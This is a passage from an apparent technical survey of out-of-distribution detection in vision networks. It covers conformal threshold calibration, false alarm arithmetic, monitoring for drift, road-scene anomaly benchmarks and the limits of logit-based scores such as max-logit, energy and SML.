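The relative spread of the false alarm rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a 1% target needs about five times as many inputs as a 5% target for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 inputs and a 1% target, the true rate could be above 1.5%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the false alarm rates varied almost exactly as predicted.

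Someone who needs an upper limit on the false alarm rate can set the threshold at a lower position in the sorted list. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests two standard bounds for the related problem of deciding which predictions a classifier should withhold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the Clopper–Pearson bound sets the threshold at the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th. The false alarm rate is then at most 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, and about 3.9% on average. The other bound, DKW, covers every threshold at once, but at 90% confidence it adds about 3.9 percentage points to each estimated rate, so it can't guarantee a 1% rate with this many inputs.

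The check in step 5 is noisy too. If steps 2 and 5 each use 1,000 inputs, a measured rate between about 3% and 7% is consistent with a 5% target. As with the choice of score, changing the threshold after a bad result requires a fresh test set.

All these figures assume independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels and consecutive video frames are not independent. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* suggests the bootstrap, which recomputes the threshold on many random resamples and measures how much it varies. For driving data, the bootstrap should resample whole drives rather than individual frames.

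### What a conformal p-value guarantees

The same calibration scores can also give each new input a conformal p-value. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the calibration scores and $S(x)$ is the score of the new input, then

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } S_i \le S(x)}{n + 1}$$

If 20 of 999 calibration inputs score no higher than the new input, the new input's p-value is 21/1000, or 2.1%. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ gives the same decisions as the threshold in step 4, but p-values are easier to compare across scores and networks because they share a common scale.

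If the new input is familiar, its p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower. This guarantee requires the new familiar inputs and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but July calibration images and January test images probably don't.

The chance that an input is familiar depends partly on how common unexpected inputs are, so a p-value of 2.1% doesn't mean that this chance is 2.1%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it would hold even if the score were a random number. An unexpected object with a high max-logit also gets a high p-value, so the detector accepts it.

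The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over inputs, so a detector with an overall rate of 5% could have a rate of 2% by day and 20% at night. Rates could also differ widely between predicted classes, which is why class-wise thresholds are used. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well, so a particular user's set may give a higher rate. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, it raises a p-value of about 2.5% to about 3.8%, so the detector flags fewer inputs.

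Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to benchmark results, allowing at most a 1% chance that the false alarm rates behind an AUROC were underestimated. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of max-logit fell from 81.0% to 79.6% and that of energy from 80.8% to 79.4%. The correction is several times larger than the gap between the two scores, but it lowers both by almost the same amount, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the ranking.

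### How many alarms are right

Even when the false alarm rate is estimated accurately, most alarms can be false if unexpected inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 990,000 familiar inputs and 10,000 unexpected ones, and its threshold keeps 95% of the familiar inputs. It will raise 49,500 false alarms and at most 10,000 correct ones.

The number of true alarms depends on the score. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy score accepted 33.01% of unexpected images on average at this threshold. At that rate, the detector would catch 6,699 of the 10,000 unexpected inputs, and about 12% of its alarms would be true. At the CIFAR-100 average of 73.60%, it would catch 2,640, and about 5% of its alarms would be true.

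In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unexpected, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the unexpected inputs and $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows how strongly this depends on $\pi$, with $f$ fixed at 5%.

| Share of inputs that are unexpected | Correct alarms, CIFAR-10 rate | Correct alarms, CIFAR-100 rate |
|---|---|---|
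| 10% | 60% | 37% |
| 1% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

With a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs, even a score that caught every unexpected input would give 49,500 false alarms and 10,000 true ones, so only 17% of alarms would be right. Raising that share much at a base rate of 1% requires a threshold that keeps far more than 95% of familiar inputs, and the detector will then miss more unexpected ones. Published FPR95 figures don't show how many more.

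For inputs that arrive in batches, the system can target the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many cases at once. The user chooses a tolerable share $q$ and sorts the p-values of the $m$ inputs from lowest to highest. The procedure finds the largest position $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags the first $i$ inputs. With a $q$ of 20% and a million inputs, flagging 5,000 of them requires p-values of at most 0.1%, so the calibration set must contain at least 999 inputs.

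If the score separates familiar from unexpected inputs poorly, the procedure flags few inputs or none. Its guarantee again holds only on average and assumes that the familiar inputs are independent, so the procedure suits a nightly review of collected photographs better than the pixels of a single road scene.

### The same arithmetic for pixels

At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Jung and colleagues reported false alarm rates of 38.13% with max-logit and 14.53% with their full method. If those rates held across a whole image of 2048 by 1024 pixels (about 2.1 million), max-logit would flag roughly 800,000 familiar pixels and the full method roughly 305,000. These counts are approximate because the rates are averages over a set of images and the benchmark leaves some pixels unscored.

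Suppose the image contains one obstacle of 50 by 50 pixels. The detector flags about 2,400 of those 2,500 pixels, so even with the full method, less than 1% of the flagged pixels belong to the obstacle.

Jung and colleagues also measured how flagging pixels affects segmentation. They applied each method's threshold to the ordinary street scenes of Cityscapes and treated flagged pixels as unexpected, which removes them from their correct class. Segmentation accuracy, measured as mean intersection over union, was 80.33% before any flagging. If the same share of each class is flagged, accuracy should fall roughly in proportion to the false alarm rate. The third column gives the accuracy calculated this way. All figures are percentages.

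| Score | False alarm rate on obstacle images | Accuracy if flags hit classes equally | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 45.63 | 43.7 | 19.22 |
| Max-logit | 38.13 | 49.7 | 26.19 |
| Full method | 14.53 | 68.7 | 68.65 |

The near-exact match for the full method is partly luck, because the two measurements come from different datasets. For the other two scores, the measured accuracy is more than 20 points lower than calculated. The most likely reason is that the flags fall mostly on classes whose scores are normally low. Every class counts equally in the mean, so flagging most pixels of the train class lowers it as much as flagging most of the road. A higher false alarm rate on Cityscapes than on the obstacle images could also contribute.

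A system doesn't have to discard the original label of a flagged pixel. But if it does, max-logit at this threshold ruins the segmentation.

Pixel rates are also a poor basis for decisions about whole images. If a single flagged pixel triggers an alarm, nearly every image will trigger one. It is better to calibrate the quantity the system acts on. For example, the user can fix the pixel threshold, measure the largest connected flagged region in each held-out familiar image, and set the system to raise an alarm only for regions larger than 99.9% of those. At 16 frames per second, one false alarm per 1,000 frames is still about 58 an hour, although they will often come in runs caused by the same stain or shadow.

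The calibration must also cover the same part of the image as the detector. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that benchmarks often score only the road, which hides false alarms elsewhere in the image.

### When the threshold stops working

The false alarm rate of a fixed threshold changes when the scores of familiar inputs shift. Suppose familiar max-logits have a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 8.7 then gives a 5% false alarm rate. If rain or a new camera makes familiar objects less distinct and lowers the mean to 11, the rate rises to 13%. At a mean of 10, it is 26%.

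A new version of the network can cause the opposite problem if it classifies just as well but every logit is 3 higher. The false alarm rate would then fall below 0.1%, and many unexpected inputs that the threshold used to catch would pass. Nobody is likely to complain, because the only symptom is that the alarms stop. Changing the image resizing or the number of classes can also move the scores.

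The conformal guarantee no longer holds after such changes. *A Few Large Shifts* advises recalibrating on new familiar data whenever the classifier, the preprocessing or the population of inputs changes. For a new network or camera, the user can recalibrate before release. Weather changes during use, so the calibration data need to cover the same range of conditions as the images used to choose the score. Preferably, the user should also check the false alarm rate in each condition.

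### Monitoring the alarm rate

The share of inputs flagged is easy to record and needs no labels. In the CIFAR-10 example, it should be about 5.6%. Both a rise and a fall deserve attention. It helps to record the share separately by camera, predicted class, weather and time of day, because the overall average can hide a large change in one group. The limits for normal variation should come from past operation, since the number of alarms varies more when they come in runs than when they are independent. The two works on selective classification also recommend statistical tests that compare the features of recent inputs with those of the original data.

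The alarm rate alone isn't enough to tell why it has changed. If it doubles to 11.2%, the false alarm rate may have risen to about 11%, or the share of unexpected inputs may have risen from 1% to 10%. The threshold needs to be reset in the first case but not in the second, where the detector is correctly flagging more unexpected inputs.

Balachandran proves that, without labels, no method can always distinguish unexpected inputs from a harmless drift in familiar ones. Suppose 5% of inputs are unexpected but look exactly like the lowest-scoring 10% of familiar inputs. Catching a share $b$ of them also flags $0.1b$ of the familiar inputs, so the detector flags $0.05b + 0.95 \times 0.1b = 0.145b$ of all inputs. The same data could have come from familiar inputs alone, after a harmless drift, and every flag would then be a false alarm. Keeping false alarms to 10% in that case requires $0.145b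 \le 0.1$, so the detector can catch at most 69% of the unexpected inputs. This is a worst case, and better results are possible when unexpected inputs are easier to separate.

Balachandran also proposes a way to recalibrate on unlabelled live data. The method estimates an upper limit for the share of unexpected inputs and reduces the number of flags to match. With a 10% false-alarm target and at most 20% unexpected inputs, it flags at most 8% of all inputs. Even if every flagged input were familiar, that would be at most 10% of the familiar ones. A further margin allows for chance. The method kept false alarms below the target in all 1,695 test cases affected by drift, but it typically made a third fewer detections than a perfectly calibrated threshold would have.

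Simpler automatic updates are risky. If the threshold is always the 5th percentile of recent scores, the alarm rate stays at 5%, which hides both drift and a sudden increase in unexpected objects. Balachandran found a more severe failure in detectors that store apparently unexpected inputs and compare later inputs with them. When unexpected inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were familiar, and the average AUROC fell by 16 points.

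Labels remove much of the ambiguity. *ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold from human feedback while controlling the false alarm rate over time. Its guarantee assumes correct labels and stable conditions. For changing conditions, the paper suggests monitoring the false alarm rate and restarting the method if it jumps.

People also have to label some accepted inputs, because they can't find misses by labelling only the alarms. This takes many labels when misses are rare. In the CIFAR-10 example, the detector accepts about 944,000 inputs, of which 3,301 are unexpected, so a random sample of 1,000 accepted inputs would contain only three or four misses on average.

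### What an alarm should trigger

The response to an alarm should depend on the share of alarms that are correct. In the CIFAR-10 example there are 7.4 false alarms for every true one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if missing an unexpected input is more than 7.4 times as bad as responding unnecessarily. At the CIFAR-100 rate, the ratio is about 19. A classifier can withhold its label and send the input to a person, but at ten seconds each, the 56,199 alarms in the CIFAR-10 example would take 156 hours to review.

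A vehicle can't brake hard at every flagged region, but it can stop treating the region as free road, slow down and check it with another sensor, such as lidar or radar. With two thresholds, the vehicle can respond with mild caution when the score falls below the higher one and brake only when it falls below the lower one. It can also wait until a region stays flagged for several frames. This removes false alarms from brief flickers, but not from a stain that looks odd in every frame. It also delays the response. Three frames at 16 per second take 0.19 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres.

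If the alarm rate changes and stays changed, the whole system needs to respond. For example, until someone recalibrates the threshold, the system could operate only in conditions where the current one still works. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues for a separate monitor that examines the whole image and determines when the pixel-level detector is reliable enough to use. That monitor's own threshold needs the same calibration and checks.

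## Testing the scores on road scenes

Most published tests of these scores in segmentation use road scenes, and the results vary widely between test sets. SML's average precision (AP) is more than 17 times that of softmax confidence on the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but less than a quarter of it on RoadObstacle21, another set of small obstacles. Which score does better depends on what each set contains and which pixels are evaluated.

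### What the test sets contain

The table describes seven sets in common use. The last two columns come from Chan and colleagues, whose measurements cover four of them.

| Test set | Unexpected objects | Images | Kinds of object | Unexpected share of scored pixels | Average object, share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | real, on the road | 100 public, 275 hidden | 7 (public images) | 0.28% | 0.13% |
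| Fishyscapes Static | pasted | 30 public, 1,000 hidden | – | – | – |
| Road Anomaly | real, from the web | 60 | – | – | – |
| StreetHazards | simulated | 1,500 | 250 models | – | – |
| BDD-Anomaly | real traffic | 810 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | real, from the web | 100 | 26 | 14.4% | 4.12% |
| RoadObstacle21 | real, on the road | 327 | 31 | 0.31% | 0.10% |

Lost and Found has the same recording setup as Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset that most of the tested networks train on. The original Lost and Found labels marked children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes has classes for both, and the Fishyscapes version corrects this. The objects are small, since 0.13% of a 2048 by 1024 pixel image is a square about 52 pixels wide.

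Static consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from PASCAL VOC. The streets match the training data, so the set tests for new objects with almost no change of scenery. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that pasted objects are often lit from the wrong direction and may sit at unnatural angles. A detector can react to these signs of editing, which a real obstacle wouldn't have.

The StreetHazards dataset is designed to avoid this problem. A driving simulator renders each object as part of the scene, with matching light and shadows. The network trains on three simulated towns, and the test images come from two others. The objects include kangaroos, helicopters and bathtubs, and the dataset's creators acknowledge that their sizes and positions may be unrealistic.

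BDD-Anomaly, from the same researchers, uses images of real American traffic. Motorcycles, trains and bicycles count as unexpected, so the training set leaves out every image that contains one. These objects look natural in their surroundings, but there are only three kinds, and Chan and colleagues found labelling mistakes in the dataset.

Road Anomaly shows animals, rocks and other hazards in varied places. RoadAnomaly21 is a revision of it, with poor images removed, labels corrected and 68 images added, so about a third of its images come from the older set. Its objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image. In a measure that counts pixels, one object of the largest size has the same weight as 80 of the smallest.

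RoadObstacle21 shows objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on Swiss and German roads, with some scenes at night or in snow. Its evaluation covers only the road. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 together form the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, whose test labels are private.

### Results for the four scores

Each cell gives AP followed by FPR95, both as percentages. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unexpected ones. The two DeepLabv3+ segmentation networks were trained on Cityscapes and use ResNet-101 and WideResNet-38 as their backbones.

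| Test set and network | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | Energy | SML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, public, ResNet-101 | 6.02 / 45.63 | 18.77 / 38.13 | 25.79 / 32.26 | 36.55 / 14.53 |
| Lost and Found, public, WideResNet-38 | 4.59 / 40.59 | 14.59 / 42.21 | 16.05 / 41.78 | 22.74 / 33.49 |
| Lost and Found, hidden, ResNet-101 | 1.77 / 44.85 | – | – | 31.05 / 21.52 |
| Static, public, ResNet-101 | 14.24 / 34.10 | 27.99 / 28.50 | – | 48.67 / 16.75 |
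| Static, hidden, ResNet-101 | 12.88 / 39.83 | – | – | 53.11 / 19.64 |
| Road Anomaly, ResNet-101 | 20.59 / 68.44 | 24.44 / 64.85 | – | 25.82 / 49.74 |
| Road Anomaly, WideResNet-38 | 15.72 / 71.38 | 18.98 / 70.48 | 19.54 / 70.17 | 17.52 / 70.70 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 27.97 / 72.02 | – | – | 46.8 / 39.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.72 / 16.6 | – | – | 3.4 / 36.8 |
| StreetHazards | 6.6 / 33.7 | 10.6 / 26.5 | – | – |
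| BDD-Anomaly | 3.7 / 24.5 | 5.4 / 14.0 | – | – |

The ResNet-101 figures, except those for energy, come from Jung and colleagues, whose SML results include boundary suppression and smoothing. The energy and WideResNet-38 figures come from *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*. The SegmentMeIfYouCan results come from *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), by Rai, Cermelli and colleagues. The last two rows come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

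Max-logit has a higher AP than softmax confidence in all seven rows that include both, and a lower FPR95 in six of them. This is stronger and more consistent evidence for max-logit than the image-classification tests gave.

There is less evidence on energy. On WideResNet-38, it beats max-logit by 1.5 points of AP on Lost and Found and by 0.6 on Road Anomaly. The gap on ResNet-101 is larger, at seven points, but Jung and colleagues didn't test energy, so the energy figure comes from a separate run and possibly from a different copy of the network.

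SML's advantage is large on both Fishyscapes sets but uncertain on Road Anomaly. With ResNet-101, SML cuts FPR95 on Road Anomaly by 15 points but raises AP by only 1.4 points. In unfamiliar scenery, many of the pixels the detector flags first are probably ordinary fences and walls, which keeps AP low. The lower FPR95 is useful, but the detector would still flag half of the familiar scene. With WideResNet-38, SML has a lower AP than either max-logit or energy.

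The SegmentMeIfYouCan rows have gaps because Chan and colleagues' original comparison includes none of the three newer scores, and Rai and colleagues added only SML. The closest result for energy is from PEBAL, a detector that uses energy after training with examples of unexpected objects. Its AP is 49.14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.98% on RoadObstacle21, but these figures are weak evidence of how energy performs on a network without that training.

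### High AUROC with low AP

On BDD-Anomaly, max-logit has an AUROC of 92.6% and an AP of only 5.4%. On StreetHazards, the figures are 89.3% and 10.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the low AP to the rarity of unexpected pixels.

AUROC hides this because it averages the share of unexpected pixels caught over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% contribute at most one percentage point. But on BDD-Anomaly, a 1% false positive rate already means nearly as many false alarms as there are unexpected pixels. A high AP therefore depends almost entirely on the detector's performance below that rate.

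Suppose one detector finds half of the unexpected pixels before its first false alarm. Another finds none until its false positive rate reaches 1%, but matches the first from there on. Their AUROCs differ by half a point and their APs by about 40 points.

Many of the early false alarms occur at the borders between objects, though Hendrycks and colleagues found this problem less severe with max-logit than with softmax confidence. They suggest that one class's logit may rise as the other's falls across a border, so the largest logit stays about the same while the softmax confidence dips.

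### Which pixels count, and what the road looks like

The objects in Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21 are similar in size and make up a similar share of the scored pixels. Neither size nor share can therefore explain why softmax confidence does much better on RoadObstacle21 than on Lost and Found, while SML does much worse.

This is probably partly because RoadObstacle21 scores only the road, which removes the false alarms at the edges of distant buildings, trees and cars. Chan and colleagues also tested softmax confidence on a larger part of the original Lost and Found data, again scoring only the road, and its AP was 30.1%. On the Fishyscapes version, which scores most of the scene, its AP was 5.6%. The share of scored pixels that were unexpected was nearly three times as large in the road-only test, but the AP was more than five times as high.

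Scoring only the road also removes much of the reason for SML, because nearly all the familiar pixels belong to one class and there is little need to put different classes on a common scale. Standardising can also discard useful information. In the earlier invented example, road had a mean max-logit of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and train had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. If the network labels an obstacle as a train with a max-logit of 5, plain max-logit easily separates it from the road, but its SML is −0.5, which is within the usual range for familiar pixels.

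If the road is instead cobbled and its max-logit falls to 10, its SML is −1.3, so SML ranks the road as more unexpected than the obstacle. Max-logit still ranks them correctly. This misranking by SML could explain the result on RoadObstacle21, although the softmax and SML figures there may come from different networks, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

Other detectors that rely on statistics from Cityscapes also fail on new road surfaces. One that models the density of the network's features had an AP of 61.7% on the road-only Lost and Found test but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to domain shift, a change in scenery or recording conditions between training and testing.

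*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes new objects from new conditions, such as a different season, place or time of day. Road tests often mix the two. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation* reports that even a network fine-tuned with examples of unexpected objects had an energy-score FPR95 of 5.88% on Lost and Found and 38.09% on Road Anomaly. The false alarms included unfamiliar fences. Some images were also harder to judge because it was unclear, for example, whether the stones in a stony road are obstacles.

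A correction that works in familiar scenery may also fail elsewhere. The same paper tested subtracting the smallest logit from the largest, because pixels at borders tend to have a very low smallest logit. Compared with max-logit on the fine-tuned network, this reduced FPR95 from 6.42% to 5.52% on Lost and Found but raised it from 39.04% to 43.40% on Road Anomaly. The two datasets also contain different objects, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of domain shift.

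### Networks, hidden images and averaging

Changing the network can matter as much as changing the score. Jung and colleagues ran their full method on Lost and Found with three smaller networks. Its AP was 14.42% with ShuffleNetV2, 16.95% with MobileNetV2 and 18.54% with ResNet-50, compared with 36.55% with ResNet-101. The smaller networks also produced coarser output maps, which may account for some of the difference. With all three, SML still had the highest AP and softmax confidence the lowest.

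Better segmentation doesn't guarantee better detection. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation* reports a segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes of 90.62% for WideResNet-38 and 80.50% for ResNet-101. Yet max-logit, standardised max-logit and energy all had lower average precision on WideResNet-38 than on ResNet-101.

The range of the logits also varies between networks. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026), they range from about −550 to 1,500 on a DeepLabv3+ network and from about −30 to 5 on SegFormer, a transformer. With 19 classes, energy and max-logit differ by at most 2.9. This difference is negligible when logits differ by hundreds, but it could change many rankings on SegFormer.

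Results can also differ between public and hidden images. On Lost and Found, SML's AP falls from 36.55% on the public images to 31.05% on the hidden ones, and its FPR95 rises from 14.53% to 21.52%. Tuning on the public images can't be the whole reason, because softmax confidence has no settings to tune and its AP also falls, from 6.02% to 1.77%. The hidden images are probably harder or contain fewer unexpected pixels. On Static, SML has a higher AP but a worse FPR95 on the hidden images.

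The public sets are also small. The 100 public Lost and Found images contain 165 objects, but they come from only 12 scenes and show seven kinds of object. A difference of one or two points could easily disappear with a different selection of images.

Averaging the measures over images, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, can also give very different results from pooling the pixels. Suppose a day image and a night image each have 99 familiar pixels and one unexpected pixel. In the day image, the familiar pixels score 10 and the unexpected one scores 7. In the night image, they score 6 and 3. The detector separates the pixels perfectly within each image, so the averaged AP is 100%. If all 200 pixels are pooled, the familiar night pixels rank as more unexpected than the unexpected day pixel, and the AP falls to about 51% and the AUROC to 75%.

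### Comparisons to avoid

Several comparisons that look natural in published tables are invalid:

- **AP on sets with different shares of unexpected pixels.** SML's 46.8% on RoadAnomaly21 is about three times the level expected by chance, but its 36.55% on Lost and Found is about 130 times.
- **StreetHazards or BDD-Anomaly against the Cityscapes-based sets.** The networks learn different classes from different images, and the published figures are averages over images.
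- **Public against hidden images.** A new method's result on public images can't show that it beats an older method's result on the hidden ones.
- **Averages over rows from different networks.** Rai and colleagues give SML an average AP of 30.28% over five sets. Their Road Anomaly figure matches the WideResNet-38 run, while Jung and colleagues' leaderboard entry used ResNet-101, so the average probably doesn't describe any single detector.

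Errors also arise when results are copied between papers. *OoDDINO* (2025), which proposes another road-scene detector, lists softmax confidence with an AP of 40.34% and an FPR95 of 10.36% on Lost and Found, which would put it far ahead of SML, at 22.74%. But *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation* gives the same two numbers the other way round, and for softmax entropy instead. The row in *OoDDINO* therefore seems to have the wrong label as well as swapped columns.

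### Where the scores stand now

These scores now perform far worse than the best road-scene detectors when used on ordinary segmentation networks. Most leading methods train with examples of unexpected objects, predict whole regions instead of separate pixels, or do both. The table gives results from Rai and colleagues, whose Mask2Anomaly method does both. Maximised entropy trains with examples of unexpected objects.

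| Method | RoadAnomaly21, AP / FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, AP / FPR95 | Object-level F1, RoadAnomaly21 | Object-level F1, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 27.97 / 72.02 | 15.72 / 16.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| SML | 46.8 / 39.5 | 3.4 / 36.8 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.47 / 15.00 | 85.07 / 0.75 | 28.7 | 48.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.20 | 48.6 | 69.8 |

The F1 score measures how well flagged regions match real objects. Missed objects and false regions both lower it. The benchmark averages the score over several overlap requirements, from 25% to 75%. Even at 25%, Chan and colleagues found that softmax confidence missed 204 of the 262 objects in RoadAnomaly21 and produced 681 false regions. On RoadObstacle21, it missed 255 of 388 objects and produced 1,494 false regions.

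Predicting regions doesn't by itself ensure good detection. Rai and colleagues also tested softmax confidence on Mask2Former, the network that Mask2Anomaly modifies. On the public Lost and Found images, softmax confidence had an AP of 10.60%. Its FPR95 was 89.35%, far worse than on the pixel-based networks.

More recent papers report the same gap. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) puts the object-level F1 of softmax confidence and SML below 15 on RoadAnomaly21 and below 12 on RoadObstacle21. Its own method improves on Mask2Anomaly's AP on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the strongest detectors overall, RbA-OE and RPL+CoroCL, train with examples of unexpected objects. The paper's own method needs no retraining and reaches an AP of 92.83% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's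 anomaly images, also well ahead of softmax confidence, max-logit and SML.

Some of this gap comes from older networks. For example, the SML result on Lost and Found in *OoDDINO* matches the earlier WideResNet-38 run. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation* makes a closer comparison by keeping the DeepLabv3+ design and fine-tuning only its last part with pasted objects. With ResNet-101, AP on Lost and Found rises from 18.77% to 67.35% for max-logit and from 25.79% to 69.93% for energy. Both scores can therefore work well on these images if the network is suitably trained.

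Energy has also done poorly in a test with laser scanners. *DriveOSS* (2026) evaluates detection in three-dimensional driving data. On the laser-only networks, energy's AUROC ranged from 46.53%, slightly worse than guessing, to 72.27%. A specialised detector, LIDO, reached 92.97%. But the best energy result had a higher AP than LIDO, at 7.96% compared with 3.35%. These figures aren't comparable with those for camera images.

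### A test for a new driving domain

Suppose a company wants to use a Cityscapes-trained network on delivery vehicles in a snowy northern city. None of the public results would tell it how well the detector will work there. A suitable test could go like this:

1. **Define the task.** List the known classes and decide whether to score only the road or the whole scene. Exclude ambiguous areas, and write down rules for difficult cases such as snowdrifts and loose stones.
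2. **Separate new objects from new scenery.** Record drives on Cityscapes-like roads and in the new city, both with and without test objects. Use the same objects in both places. If false alarms increase on the empty northern roads, the scenery is responsible.
3. **Use many real objects.** Vary their kind, distance and position, and include night and bad weather. Pasted objects are useful for finding bugs but shouldn't determine the final result. Count separate objects and scenes, not frames. Even if the detector finds every object, it takes 59 independent ones to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%.
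4. **Keep whole drives and kinds of object apart.** Use some to choose the score and threshold, and keep the others for the final test.
5. **Compare all the scores on the same network.** Test SML with and without its spatial steps. Compute its class statistics once from Cityscapes and once from separate drives in the new city. The second set needs no manual labels, but the drives should contain few unexpected objects.
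6. **Pool the pixels and fix the threshold in advance.** Report AP together with the share of unexpected pixels, and state the FPR95 convention. Then count the objects found at each distance and the false regions per hour on empty roads.
7. **Include a stronger detector.** Run a region-based or specially trained detector on the same drives, and compare its accuracy and running time with those of the simple scores.
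8. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Resample whole drives and recompute the differences between detectors. If the ranking changes often, record more drives before choosing one.

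## Confident wrong predictions that the scores miss

In most tests, some unexpected objects score as high as ordinary familiar ones. A threshold high enough to catch them would also flag much of the familiar data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks, with almost the same range of softmax confidence as for real trucks. Training had only required the network to find features that distinguish trucks from cars, and a dog can have some of those features too. The photographs clearly showed dogs, so mislabelled images weren't the cause.

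### How an unfamiliar object gets a high logit

The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit from the feature vector $h$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weight vector and bias of class $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $w_k$ and the feature vector. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so only the length and direction of the feature vector differ between inputs. The max-logit is high when the feature vector is long and points in roughly the same direction as the weight vector of a known class.

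The table shows four invented inputs to a network whose weight vectors all have length 2 and whose biases are zero.

| Input | Length of feature vector | Cosine with best-matching class | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real truck | 6 | 0.90 | 10.8 |
| New object, weak features | 3 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| New object, features unlike any class | 6 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| Dog with strong truck features | 6.5 | 0.85 | 11.1 |

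Max-logit easily separates the two middle objects from the truck, but it ranks the dog as more familiar than the truck. Objects from new classes tend to have shorter feature vectors, as Vaze and colleagues discuss, but individual objects can be exceptions.

The energy score can't correct this error, because it is never below the max-logit. If the dog's max-logit is above the energy detector's threshold, the detector accepts the dog whatever its other logits are.

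Standardising doesn't help either. In the earlier invented example, road had a mean max-logit of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.5. An obstacle that the network labels as road with a max-logit of 12.3 has an SML of 0.2, which is typical for road. If the road scores follow a normal distribution, about 58% of real road pixels score lower than the obstacle, and the detector would have to flag all of them to catch it.

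### The limit on scores that use only logits

Two inputs with the same logits get the same score from any method that uses only the logits. This applies to softmax confidence, max-logit, energy and SML. It also applies to the method of Shijo and colleagues, which adds selected lower logits to the largest one, and to any detector trained only on logits. The lower logits can reveal an unexpected object that max-logit misses, but only if they differ from those of familiar inputs.

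A detector that uses only the logits cannot separate two groups of inputs whose logits have the same distribution. Suppose a network labels some dogs as trucks, and the logits for these dogs have the same distribution as those for real trucks. A detector that catches half of these dogs will also flag about half of the real trucks.

Li and colleagues conclude that no method based on the network's uncertainty could separate the dogs from the trucks in their example. Their plot doesn't quite show this, because it compares softmax confidences. Inputs with the same confidence can have very different max-logits, so the dogs may have had lower max-logits than the trucks.

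Sometimes an unexpected object has unusual features but ordinary logits. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. Its 1,000 weight vectors can span at most 1,000 dimensions of the feature space, which leaves at least 1,048 dimensions that have no effect on any logit. Moving a feature vector along those dimensions doesn't change any score computed only from the logits. A common Vision Transformer size has only 768 features, so its 1,000 logits need not lose information this way, though max-logit still uses only one of them.

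In other cases the input's features also match those of a known class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they plotted the two main directions of variation in its features, dogs overlapped almost entirely with cats. They also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average of the nearest known class, allowing for how much features normally vary. Its AUROC for detecting dogs was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

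### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that max-logit works mainly because new objects lack familiar features and that the presence of new features contributes little. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) later examined this hypothesis with deliberately altered images in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*.

The reasoning starts from the same formula for the logit, written as a sum over features:

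$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{k,j}\,h_j$$

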